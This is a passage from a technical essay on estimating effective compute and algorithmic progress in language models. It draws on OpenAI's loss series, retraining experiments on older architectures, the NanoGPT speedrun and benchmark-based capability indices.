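Rounding also makes a large difference. With exactly 0.99, 0.91 and 0.76, the three results fall to about 85, 200 and 790. The eightfold assumption matters even more. With E at 0.5, assuming a fourfold rise from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would lower the result from 350 to 50, while assuming a sixteenfold rise would increase it to 2,500. GPT-4 presumably also used better methods than GPT-3.5. If those methods were worth a factor of two, an eightfold rise in training compute would mean a sixteenfold rise in effective compute.

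The calculation is more reliable for GPT-5, because its loss was much closer to GPT-4's. If GPT-5's loss was between 0.90 and 0.85, its base model had about 1.5 to 8 times GPT-4's effective compute, with E at 0.5. Setting E to 0 lowers the upper end to 7, and setting it to 0.65 raises it to 10, while the lower end barely changes. Even a factor of 8 is modest compared with earlier generations, each of which had about a hundred times the training compute of the one before and also used better methods.

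### A check from Microsoft's model

MAI-2 Base is useful here because something is known about both its loss and its hardware. According to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026), which calls it MAI-Base-2, Microsoft trained it on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for 38 days in August and September 2026. The model is sparse and uses 80 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token.

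At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, those chips would perform about 5.3e25 FLOP, or 2.5 times the estimate for GPT-4. This is probably too high, because it would be enough to train a model with 80 billion active parameters on 110 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek used only 33 trillion for V4 Pro, its large 2026 model. If Microsoft used 30 trillion, the total would be 1.4e25 FLOP, less than the estimate for GPT-4.

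On the curve with E at 0.5, a loss of 0.819 corresponds to about 27 times GPT-4's effective compute. Dividing by 2.5 or by 0.7 leaves an efficiency gain of roughly 11 to 40 times between March 2023 and September 2026. Extending the trend from *Algorithmic progress in language models* over those 42 months gives 32 times. The old trend therefore fits reasonably well, even though it was measured on Wikipedia and newspaper text, using mostly much smaller models. The comparison still depends on the eightfold assumption, and a range this wide would include many other predictions.

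The same division is possible for OpenAI's model at 0.76, but the result is less certain. The rough estimate of 8e26 to 1e27 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra is about 40 to 50 times GPT-4's training compute. If GPT-6.2 used a similar amount, its effective compute of 350 times GPT-4's implies an efficiency gain of 7 to 9 times. Using the other rows of the table widens the range to 3 to 40 times. On the middle figures, most of the fall in loss came from a much larger training run.

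OpenAI's explanation is compatible with that. Pachocki attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investments in compute. He attributes only a smaller part to AI systems automating the research, although he says that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

### Why better methods hardly showed before 2026

The flat stretch is strange if pretraining methods kept improving at the pace Ho and colleagues found. Halving the required compute every 8.4 months makes each FLOP about 15 times as effective over the 33 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. On the middle curve, a run with exactly GPT-4's compute should then have reached a loss of about 0.83 by the end of 2025. That is about half of the whole fall from 0.913 to 0.761, which is too much to describe as little change. Even at the slow end of the interval, a fivefold gain, the loss should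 have reached 0.86.

OpenAI may have used better methods to make its models cheaper to run instead of to lower the loss. A company with a very large number of users can save a lot by building a smaller model that predicts about as well as the old one. Overtraining also makes models cheaper to run without lowering the loss. If so, the gains existed during the flat stretch and showed up in the loss when OpenAI trained larger models again.

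It is also possible that OpenAI's pretraining methods improved more slowly in those years because its researchers and experiments were focused on reinforcement learning. We can't distinguish between these explanations using the published series alone. We would also need each base model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, and OpenAI discloses neither. Microsoft's result suggests that large efficiency gains were available by the summer of 2026, but it doesn't show how many of them had been available in 2024.

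The loss of GPT-5's base model is a more or less direct measure of how well it predicted text. But it would understate how much better OpenAI had become at pretraining if the company had been using its progress to make inference cheaper instead of lowering the loss.

### Could the flat stretch be an artefact?

Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI scaling, is concerned that the shape of the chart comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has only a little held-out text. An unusually hard passage affects all the models, since they are tested on the same text. The greater danger is that results on a small sample from a single codebase depend on a particular skill that changed at a different pace from prediction in general.

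The chart may not correct for a change in tokenizer. OpenAI switched from cl100k, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used, to o200k with GPT-4o in 2024. Log-perplexity is an average per token. If the new tokenizer fits more text into each token, the same text has fewer tokens and each one is harder to predict, so a model that predicts the text exactly as well as before will have a higher loss per token.

If the new tokens are 3% longer on OpenAI's code, a model as good as GPT-4 would score 0.940 instead of 0.913, and a newer model that scored 0.913 would have more than twice GPT-4's effective compute. This error would make the improvement in the years after GPT-4 look smaller than it was. It should not affect the decline in 2026, as long as OpenAI kept the newer tokenizer throughout.

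Pachocki says he used the internal codebase as the test because OpenAI relies most on that measurement today. He also warns that it would be a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI had trained them on. Later models could have a milder form of the same problem. If OpenAI increased the share of code in its training text, its models would get better at predicting code without necessarily improving as much at anything else. This would exaggerate progress, so it can't explain the flat stretch and, if anything, makes it more surprising.

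This objection applies more strongly to the 2026 decline. Newer models may also have trained on text that more closely resembles the snapshot, for example because it uses the same software libraries. Microsoft's 0.819 is somewhat reassuring because it shows that another company's model did nearly as well on the same code. But Exame reports that Microsoft holds a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property until 2032, so its model is not a completely independent test.

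A second set of losses, measured on ordinary prose, would help with most of these doubts. Pachocki says that comparing the older and newer models on general text should still be informative.

### Bits per byte and the choice of text

Comparisons between developers are harder, because they usually have different tokenizers. Suleyman suggests reporting bits per byte instead. A byte is a fixed unit of stored text, roughly one letter in English, and its size doesn't depend on how anybody cuts the text into tokens. The conversion divides the loss per token by the average number of bytes in a token, and by ln 2 (about 0.693) to turn natural-log units into bits:

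bits per byte = loss per token / (0.693 × bytes per token)

Suppose one developer's model has a loss of 0.80 with tokens that average 4 bytes, and another's has a loss of 0.85 with tokens that average 4.4 bytes. The second model is the better predictor because it scores 0.279 bits per byte, compared with 0.289 for the first, even though its log-perplexity is higher.

Bits per byte doesn't help compare models if their developers test on different text. OpenAI's code is confidential, and Suleyman calls Microsoft's access to it a special case. Developers could all use a published test set, but its text could then get into training data.

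Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) shows how much the result depends on the held-out text, even when everything else is the same. Magic, a small company that makes coding models, trained four models with roughly 1e21 to 1.6e24 FLOP of compute, measured their bits per byte on held-out text and fitted a scaling curve. It then ran other developers' open base models on the same text and used the curve to estimate how much compute its own recipe would have needed to match each one.

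DeepSeek V4 Pro took 9.7e24 FLOP to pretrain and scored 0.202 bits per byte on private code. Magic's curve reaches that score at about 2e23 FLOP, which makes Magic's recipe 48 times as efficient. The multiplier is 45 on research papers and 127 on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Among papers, it ranges from 21 in mathematics to 120 in computer science.

The order of the other models changes too. Measured on code, Moonshot's Kimi K2 used its compute about one and a half times as efficiently as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, but on the mathematics solutions, Nemotron was almost four times as efficient as Kimi K2. The order reversed because the developers chose different training text, and perhaps methods that suit different kinds of text.

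These are a company's claims about its own product, and Magic aims its training at coding and AI research, so tests in those areas favour it. Part of the test code came from Magic's own codebase. Another model, Kimi K3, wrote the mathematics solutions, so that test also measures how well a model predicts the way Kimi K3 writes. But Magic could remove test passages only from its own training data, so the open models would have an advantage on any passages they had already trained on.

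TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2* reports a similar claim by Microsoft, that MAI-2 Base was 4 to 12 times as efficient in pretraining as DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model. Magic's figure of 48 is 4 to 12 times as large as Microsoft's, but unless both companies used the same text, that ratio could easily be wrong by a factor of several as a comparison of their methods.

### Loss and capability

For comparing GPT-4 with models released since late 2024, the most serious limit on OpenAI's list is that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower perplexity. In the test, a model predicts the next token of a fixed text immediately, without writing out intermediate steps. The score therefore doesn't reflect better use of those steps, which Epoch AI roughly estimates is worth about ten times the pretraining compute. It also doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, because the test is run on the model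 before that training.

The estimate that GPT-5 has 1.5 to 8 times GPT-4's effective compute applies only to its base model. Multiplying it by ten to account for reasoning would give 15 to 80 times, but this assumes that reasoning helps GPT-5's base model as much as it helped the base models used to estimate the factor of ten. It also assumes that a single factor can describe gains that are large in mathematics and much smaller elsewhere.

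Pachocki gives pretraining more credit than this division suggests. He writes that pretraining creates latent abilities and later training brings them out. He says GPT-4 could already make productive use of a chain of thought, and that this motivated OpenAI to develop reasoning models. If he is right, some of the gains between 2023 and 2025 were delayed results of GPT-4's pretraining, even though OpenAI realised them through reinforcement learning. Both accounts are consistent with a flat loss, since they differ only over which stage should get the credit for a gain that needed both.

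He also reports that OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year, and that groundbreaking results began when it moved to a model at about 0.76. thezvi accepts this account but questions how much the lower loss contributed, because everything else about the models was improving over the same period. Separating the effect of lower loss from the effect of those other improvements would require a comparison in which OpenAI gave the same post-training to base models at 0.85 and 0.76, and there isn't one.

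Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers say that a low loss does not prove a model is accurate. Loss measures how well a model predicts what people actually wrote, including their mistakes, rather than whether it is right.

In one of Magic's comparisons, the model with the lower loss solved far fewer problems after post-training. Nemotron 3 Ultra's base model scored 0.619 bits per byte on the worked mathematics solutions, against 0.678 for DeepSeek V4 Pro's. But when Magic gave the finished models 400 private competition problems, Nemotron solved 27% and DeepSeek 65%. Magic suspects that Nvidia's post-training of Nemotron was weaker.

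## Evidence from retraining older designs

Finished models differ in network design, training text and size all at once, so researchers can't tell from their published losses which change produced a gain. Retraining is the only kind of evidence on effective compute that isolates one change. Researchers train models with and without the change on the same text, at several levels of compute, and plot loss against compute for each version. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) at a given loss is the ratio of the compute that the two versions needed to reach it.

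Hans Gundlach and colleagues used this design in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to study innovations from 2012 to 2023. They wanted to find the sources of the roughly 22,000-fold saving implied by the trend that Ho and colleagues had fitted to published losses.

### Removing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues began their experiments with a transformer of only 3.6 million parameters. They swapped one component at a time for an older or alternative version, retuned the learning rate (the size of each training update) and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, which every version could achieve.

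| Newer choice | Older choice | What it controls | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each layer | Normalising after it | Size of the signals inside the network | 1.87× |
| AdamW | Plain gradient descent (SGD) | How training updates the parameters | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal encoding | How the model represents word order | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU | GeLU | The function applied inside each layer | 1.17× |
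| RMSNorm | LayerNorm | The formula for normalising | 1.09× |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | How the learning rate falls during training | Under 1.05× |

None of these gains reaches a factor of two, and they don't simply multiply. The separate results for four components (the activation function, normalisation, position encoding and schedule) implied that reverting them all would reduce efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but when the researchers did so, the measured factor was 1.33. A likely reason is that a single old part fits badly into a modern design, which makes its modern replacement look more valuable than it was when it first appeared. The mismatch may be smaller, because comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives a loss of 2.7 times.

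### Three designs at increasing scale

Gundlach and colleagues next tested whether the gains change with model size. They trained three families of models on the same web text: a modern transformer, an early transformer with the four older components, and an LSTM. The LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading design before the transformer appeared in 2017, reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. The models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each family.

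The researchers subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to each family. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the early one and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two transformer curves are nearly parallel, so the later components save about the same proportion of compute at every size tested. The LSTM's curve is much flatter. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

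An innovation like the transformer is a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its compute saving grows or shrinks with the size of the training run.

### How one innovation can be worth 3 or 30

Suppose an old method has an exponent of 0.075 and a new one has an exponent of 0.1. With the new method, a thousandfold increase in compute halves the reducible loss. With the old method, halving it takes about a ten-thousandfold increase. If the new method starts with a CEG of 3, the gap widens like this:

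| Reducible loss | Compute with the old method | Compute with the new method | CEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 3e18 | 1e18 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 3e22 | 1e21 | 30 |
| 0.4 | 3e26 | 1e24 | 300 |

Nobody invents anything between one row and the next. Developers only train larger models with the same two methods. In general, if the CEG is f(C₀) when the old method uses compute C₀, then at compute C it is:

f(C) = f(C₀) × (C/C₀)^(1 − a_old/a_new)

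When the exponents a_old and a_new differ, "the gain at 3e22 FLOP" depends on which method used 3e22 FLOP. In the table, the old method used 3e22 and the gain is 30. If the new method used 3e22 instead, the old one would need about 2.8e24 to match it, a gain of about 90.

The choice of reference method can also determine whether any progress appears. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that trains sparse transformers with more compute every year and changes nothing else. Its algorithmic efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at twofold when measured against dense transformers, a growth rate of zero.

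### Accounting for the 22,000-fold gain

To estimate the total gain by 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3e22 FLOP, their figure for the training compute of a typical notable model that year. They estimate that moving from LSTMs to early transformers improved compute efficiency by a factor of 352 at that scale.

Dividing compute better between parameters and training text added another factor of 3.7. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had recommended using most of any extra compute to add parameters. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and training text should grow about equally, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after their model. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the factor of 3.7 from published scaling laws instead of measuring it. Their formula gives a factor of 1.2 at 1e20 FLOP and about 60 at GPT-4's estimated 2.1e25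 FLOP. The historical gain may have been smaller, because it is unclear how many developers had followed the older rule.

The remaining changes contribute a factor of 2.6, which includes an estimate from other studies that sparse models save a factor of two, bringing the total to about 3,360. This is 15% of 22,000, or about four fifths on a logarithmic scale, where factors add instead of multiplying. The unexplained factor of 6.5 might come from better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or errors in the exponents. In the small experiments, all the tested changes together gained a factor of 7.9, or about 76 after including published estimates for sparse models, data and tokenizers.

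The large total depends on extrapolating far beyond the experiments. By the 6ND formula, their biggest transformer run took about 2e17 FLOP, and the 2023 estimate is for runs about 60,000 times larger. Changing the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by up to 25% either way, while holding the loss measured at 1e16 FLOP fixed, gives totals from 485 to 35,860, compared with the original 3,360. Researchers have also put far more effort into scaling transformers than LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might have a steeper curve.

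Here too, the estimated gain depends heavily on which model's compute is held fixed. On the fitted curves, an LSTM would need about 1.8e25 FLOP, close to GPT-4's total, to match an early transformer trained with 1.3e22. That is a gain of about 1,400-fold, near the paper's figure of about 1,300 for the transformer and Chinchilla scaling combined. But an early transformer would need about 6e19 FLOP to match an LSTM trained with 1.3e22, a gain of only about 230-fold.

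The 22,000 figure is also uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues cite economist Parker Whitfill's argument that the newest models' larger compute budgets may have inflated it by about a factor of ten. If he is right, the experiments would account for more progress than actually occurred. The experiments are much better evidence that the LSTM and transformer curves have different slopes than of the exact gain in 2023.

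### Which improvements depend on scale

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, divide innovations into compute-dependent ones, which bring most of their benefit in large runs, and compute-independent ones, which help at every scale. Using published results, they estimate a CEG of 20 to 50 for the transformer, which they class as compute-dependent, and 1.7 for rotary position encoding, which they class as compute-independent.

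They then tested several innovations by retraining small versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, for 50,000 steps. A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

| Change | CEG at about 50 million parameters | CEG at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
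| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier ones, went from harmful to nearly neutral. So did multi-query attention, which shares part of the calculation to save memory. This fits the idea that both need scale, but neither became beneficial in these tests. Oddly, sparse attention reached a lower loss than the baseline in the larger model (3.418 compared with 3.542), which by the paper's definition should give a CEG above 1.

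The combined gain from the improvements classed as compute-independent doesn't look constant either. It fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. Two sizes this close together can't establish a trend, and the short training runs might have affected the results. Still, "compute-independent" here can only mean that a change helped at both sizes.

Estimates of the CEG of sparse models depend heavily on the comparison used. Sanderson and colleagues put it at 7 to 11, while Gundlach and colleagues use 2. The 11 comes from comparing the GPU hours of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which differ in many ways besides sparsity. Retraining experiments are meant to avoid this problem, but Sanderson and colleagues left sparse models out of theirs because such models are hard to train at the small sizes used.

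### The NanoGPT speedrun

A public contest provides a longer record of small-scale progress. Contestants must train a network to a loss of 3.28 or less on FineWeb, a fixed web dataset, using eight H100 chips (Ecosyste.ms, *modded-nanogpt*). METR (2026) describes the contest as a small-scale version of pretraining with a public history of contributions.

The baseline was a 45-minute training run in which Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reproduced the smallest GPT-2. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the time fell to 3 minutes in January 2025. By May 2026 the record was 81.2 seconds, according to *modded nanoGPT WR* by djdumpling (2026), one of the students who set it. That is a 33-fold speed-up since May 2024. Most of it came in the first eight months, when training became 15 times faster, compared with 2.2 times over the next sixteen.

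Further gains have become expensive. The students tried dozens of ideas without success before a change to the attention mechanism let them cut 30 training steps and save 0.6 seconds. METR (2026) estimates that each additional 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

The contest fixes the hardware and the target, so nobody can win by buying more chips or choosing an easier test. But the 33-fold gain is in time, not in FLOP. Some entries reduce the number of operations needed, for example through a better optimiser, while others make the same chips do more operations per second. FlashAttention, for instance, cut training time from 484 to 320 minutes in the larger model tested by Sanderson and colleagues, but its CEG was exactly 1. The contest runs are also very small. In 81 seconds, eight H100s can perform only about 6e17 FLOP at 16-bit precision, some 30 million times less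 than GPT-4's training compute, so a method that wins the contest may not help at GPT-4's scale.

Comparisons are harder to interpret when the hardware also changes. Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), calculates that OpenAI paid about $43,000 to train the full GPT-2 in 2019 and that he can now beat its benchmark score for about $73, partly thanks to methods from the speedrun. The cost fell about 600-fold, but judging by the peak speeds of the chips used, the number of operations available to each run fell only about 27-fold. If both runs used their chips about equally well, cheaper computing accounts for the remaining factor of about 22.

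Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, say that algorithmic progress has cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 since 2019. Training time and compute fall by the same factor only if the hardware stays the same.

### Algorithmic progress as a residual

Economists often measure productivity as a residual, the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital doesn't explain. Cunningham and colleagues point out that estimates of algorithmic progress usually work the same way. If A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute, the standard model is:

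capability = A × T

Researchers can observe capability and compute, so they divide one by the other and call the result A. This goes wrong when better algorithms need more compute to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose A stays at 1,000 while compute rises from 10 to 100, and capability rises a hundredfold, from 100 to 10,000. Someone who assumes the standard model will divide by the tenfold rise in compute and conclude that algorithms improved tenfold, although they did not change. If compute then stays at 100, even raising A to a million adds nothing. Capability did rise faster than compute, but it would be a mistake to expect the same rate of progress without further scaling.

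Cunningham and colleagues write that Gundlach's team showed conclusively that the standard model is wrong. That seems fair for the change from LSTMs to transformers, unless better tuning would remove the difference in slope. It is less clear for the post-2017 changes the team tested, because the two transformer curves were almost parallel. Cunningham and colleagues still use the product of A and T in their own main calculation, and say that improving on it would require efficiency estimates at several scales.

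They also consider why past progress favoured large runs. Developers' compute budgets were growing fast, which gave them a strong reason to look for methods that suited large runs and let them test those methods. If compute stopped growing, researchers might turn to methods that get more out of small runs, as some academic groups already do. Past gains could then overstate or understate future ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* also treats scale-dependence as evidence against extrapolating from the past, though only weak evidence.

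Similar published rates do not necessarily corroborate each other. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that imply halving times of six to eight months, but argues that they describe completely different things. Two concern training efficiency and the third concerns inference.

### What GPT-4's compute is worth today

A phrase such as "GPT-4 was worth X of today's compute" is therefore incomplete. Suppose today's methods can match GPT-4's loss with a tenth of its compute, 2.1e24 FLOP instead of 2.1e25. The same factor applies to a new run of 1e27 FLOP only if the old and new curves have the same slope, in which case GPT-4's methods would need 1e28 FLOP to match it. If the exponents are 0.09 for GPT-4's methods and 0.1 for today's, the older methods would need about 2e28 FLOP, so the gain rises from 10 at GPT-4's level to 20 at the new model's.

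The correction for GPT-4 is probably much smaller than the LSTM results might suggest. GPT-4 was already a transformer, and DeepMind had published the Chinchilla rule a year before GPT-4 came out. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule make up 88% of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct up to 2023. A later model can't get those same gains over GPT-4.

Small differences in slope still matter over a large range of compute, though. If the exponents of 0.089 and 0.093 for early and modern transformers held at every scale, the CEG between them would double or triple from 1e16 FLOP to GPT-4's compute. Newer methods may differ more in slope. Gundlach and colleagues say that better ways of scaling sparse models, developed after the period they studied, could bring further scale-dependent gains.

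A complete statement of an efficiency gain names a reference method, a level of performance and a test. For example, the gain of 11 to 40 times calculated earlier for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base is relative to GPT-4's methods, at the loss MAI-2 Base reached on OpenAI's code. The gain might be different at GPT-4's loss, so Microsoft might need more or less than a fortieth to an eleventh of GPT-4's compute to match it.

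### Data, capability and later training

These experiments provide little evidence about the effect of training data, because Gundlach's team trained all its models on the same text. Other researchers have claimed a tenfold efficiency gain for one modern dataset, though most of the older web datasets they compared differed by no more than a factor of three.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a study in which Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han trained published model recipes, from GPT-2 to the open model OLMo-2, on older and newer text. The oldest dataset contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Newer datasets draw on far more of the internet and use trained classifiers to choose text that improves models. Better data accounted for most of the progress, although Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that the work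 on models was much less important. The experiment was also fairly small, but if the result holds for larger runs, much of the gain counted as algorithmic progress in the fitted trends came from choosing better text. Epoch AI suggests that "algorithmic progress" may be a misnomer.

The main results in all these experiments are also about pretraining, and most measure loss. Some methods that made models much more useful, such as fine-tuning them to follow instructions, hardly change pretraining efficiency. Neither Gundlach's team nor Sanderson's tested reinforcement learning or reasoning, so their CEGs can help explain how GPT-5's base model differs from GPT-4's but not what OpenAI gained by training it to reason. Gundlach's team suspects that the effects of reinforcement learning may also depend on scale, in which case a single multiplier for it would not hold at every scale, just as one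 for the transformer does not.

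## Evidence from benchmark scores

Loss measurements and retraining experiments mostly cover pretraining. Benchmark scores come from finished models, so they also reflect gains from reinforcement learning and test-time reasoning. But a single benchmark can distinguish models only within a narrow range of ability. The original GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Researchers therefore have to combine many benchmarks to compare models released several years apart.

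### Joining benchmarks on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe a way to do this. It gives each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The predicted score is:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope controls how quickly scores rise around that point, and is steeper when the benchmark's tasks are similar in difficulty.

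Ho and colleagues put GPT-4's ability at 1.60, o1's at 2.28 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On three invented benchmarks, each with a slope of 3, the formula predicts these scores:

| Benchmark | GPT-4 | o1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (difficulty 0) | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Medium (difficulty 2) | 23% | 70% | 88% |
| Hard (difficulty 4) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2% |

Only the medium benchmark separates the three models well. The easy one would be useful for comparing GPT-4 with its predecessors, and the hard one for comparing GPT-5 with its successors. The scores of models tested on two of the benchmarks show how much harder one is than the other, so a chain of overlapping benchmarks can connect models that have no useful benchmark in common.

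Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, then looked for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the scores. Many solutions fit equally well, because doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does adding the same number to every ability and difficulty. They therefore fixed WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1, which gives the scale an arbitrary zero point and unit.

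Predictions based on a single number per model explained, on average, 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Random subsets of the benchmarks also gave similar rates of progress. The exceptions look like specialisation. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software bugs, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images.

The choice of benchmarks still matters. Splitting one benchmark into two halves would roughly double its weight without adding any new information. The collection also leans toward mathematics and reasoning, where recent training methods have helped most. The method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which nearly every model still scores close to zero.

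### What a point on the index is worth

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this method to a growing set of results and uses a more readable scale. The table gives Epoch AI's scores for four OpenAI models and rough figures for their training compute.

| Model | ECI | Training compute relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 125.8 | 1 |
| o1 | 142.7 | No good estimate |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | About 2.5 |
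| GPT-6 Astra | 167 | Perhaps 40 to 50 |

GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4 with about 2.5 times the training compute. Astra scored another 17 points higher with perhaps 16 to 20 times as much compute as GPT-5. The larger increase in compute came with the smaller gain, so a point doesn't represent a fixed amount of compute. Points measure how well a model does on tests, and the compute needed to gain one depends on the developer's methods.

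Measuring effective compute requires estimating how much compute a benchmark point would have taken with *fixed* methods. The estimate has to come from models that differ in size but little else.

### Separating compute from methods

For this purpose, Ho and colleagues assumed that ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b

The number k is the return to compute, and b is the quality of the methods. A developer can raise C by training with more compute or by finding better methods, which raise b.

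The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, each with four models of different sizes trained on the same recipe. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of ability. Using this k to calculate b for other models shows that b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models of their day. The compute needed for a fixed ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

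This central estimate is very uncertain because k appears in the exponent. The three Llama families give quite different answers:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly compute saving, most capable models | Yearly compute saving, most efficient models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× (2 to 10) | 8× (6 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× (1 to 10) | 4× (3 to 6) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× (7 to 50) | 30× (20 to 40) |

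The estimates range from 1× a year, which means no progress, to 50×, which is far more than anyone had estimated from loss. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. The last column uses the models with the highest b at each time, whether or not they were the most capable. This gives somewhat faster progress, with a central estimate of 9× a year.

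They also tried a regression that estimates the effects of compute and release date together, which gave 20× a year, with an interval of 7 to 40. Like the trend fitted to published losses, this estimate is weak because compute and methods improved together. Estimating k from all models at once, regardless of recipe, has a more predictable bias. Larger models also tended to use newer methods, so the fit attributes some of the benefit of those methods to compute. This approach gave only 2.7× a year for the most capable models.

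All these versions assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. The retraining experiments gave reason to doubt this assumption, and Ho and colleagues had too few models to test it.

The same k gives a rough conversion from ability to effective compute. Judging by GPT-4 and GPT-5, one unit of ability is about 23 ECI points, so with Llama-like methods a tenfold increase in compute would add about 9 points (6 to 11, depending on the family). GPT-4.5 is a useful test of this conversion because it was mainly a larger model and did not use test-time reasoning. It scored 0.49 units above GPT-4, equivalent to about 18 times the compute. This is reasonably close to the hardware estimate, which was about 12 times GPT-4's training compute.

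The same calculation gives GPT-5 about 500 times GPT-4's compute, with estimates from 190 to 6,300 times across the three families. The illustrative calculation from prediction loss gave GPT-5's base model only 1.5 to 8 times GPT-4's compute. The gap between the two results is far larger than the factor of ten that Epoch AI suggested for reasoning.

Some of the remainder could come from further progress in reinforcement learning. Some probably comes from the conversion, which treats a gain in mathematics from reasoning as if a larger Llama could have produced the same gain. Nobody has trained a model without reasoning at five hundred times GPT-4's compute, or about 1e28 FLOP, so we don't know what such a model would score.

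### Measuring catch-up directly

MIRI's estimate of 16 to 60 times a year does not use k. Its author combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores from the Intelligence Index, then an average of ten benchmarks, published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. For each of a series of score thresholds, the author found the first model to reach it and every later model that reached it with less compute than any before. A line through these models shows how fast the compute needed to reach each threshold fell.

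The median over all thresholds was a 16-fold fall per year. An average weighted toward thresholds with better data was 57-fold, which the author rounds to 60. In MIRI's results, the yearly factor varied widely by threshold. It was 8.6 at a score of 20, 210 at 25, and about 30,000 at 45. Leaving out the threshold of 45 would lower the weighted average to about 25.

The estimate that compute requirements fall 30,000-fold in a year is implausible. The first model to score 45 was xAI's Grok 3, which used a very large amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also passed the threshold with much less compute. This gap between the companies existed before either model came out, but the method counts it as progress made within that week. The data for this threshold cover less than seven months, and extrapolating to a full year exaggerates the trend further.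 The trend is still very steep without Grok 3, so other models contribute to the problem too.

Ho and colleagues point out a similar problem. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. If that reduction were repeated every month, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year. Their direct comparisons gave yearly reductions by factors of 2 to 400, with a median of about 10. They considered these estimates less reliable than those from their main method. MIRI's author disagrees, because the direct comparisons draw on many more models than the twelve Llama models used to estimate k.

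The same analysis also compares two models from one developer, which removes the differences between companies. Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model used about a tenth of the training compute and performed better with reasoning turned on. A tenfold saving in that time equals about 40-fold per year. The base models were very close in ability, so reasoning can't explain all of the saving. However, the smaller model cost more to use, because its price per token was similar and it wrote many more tokens.

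### Why catching up is faster

A developer catching up to an existing model has several advantages over the developer that reached that frontier first. It already knows that the goal is possible, and may know some of the methods. It can also use the existing model to generate training data or to teach a smaller model. The first developer may have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods.

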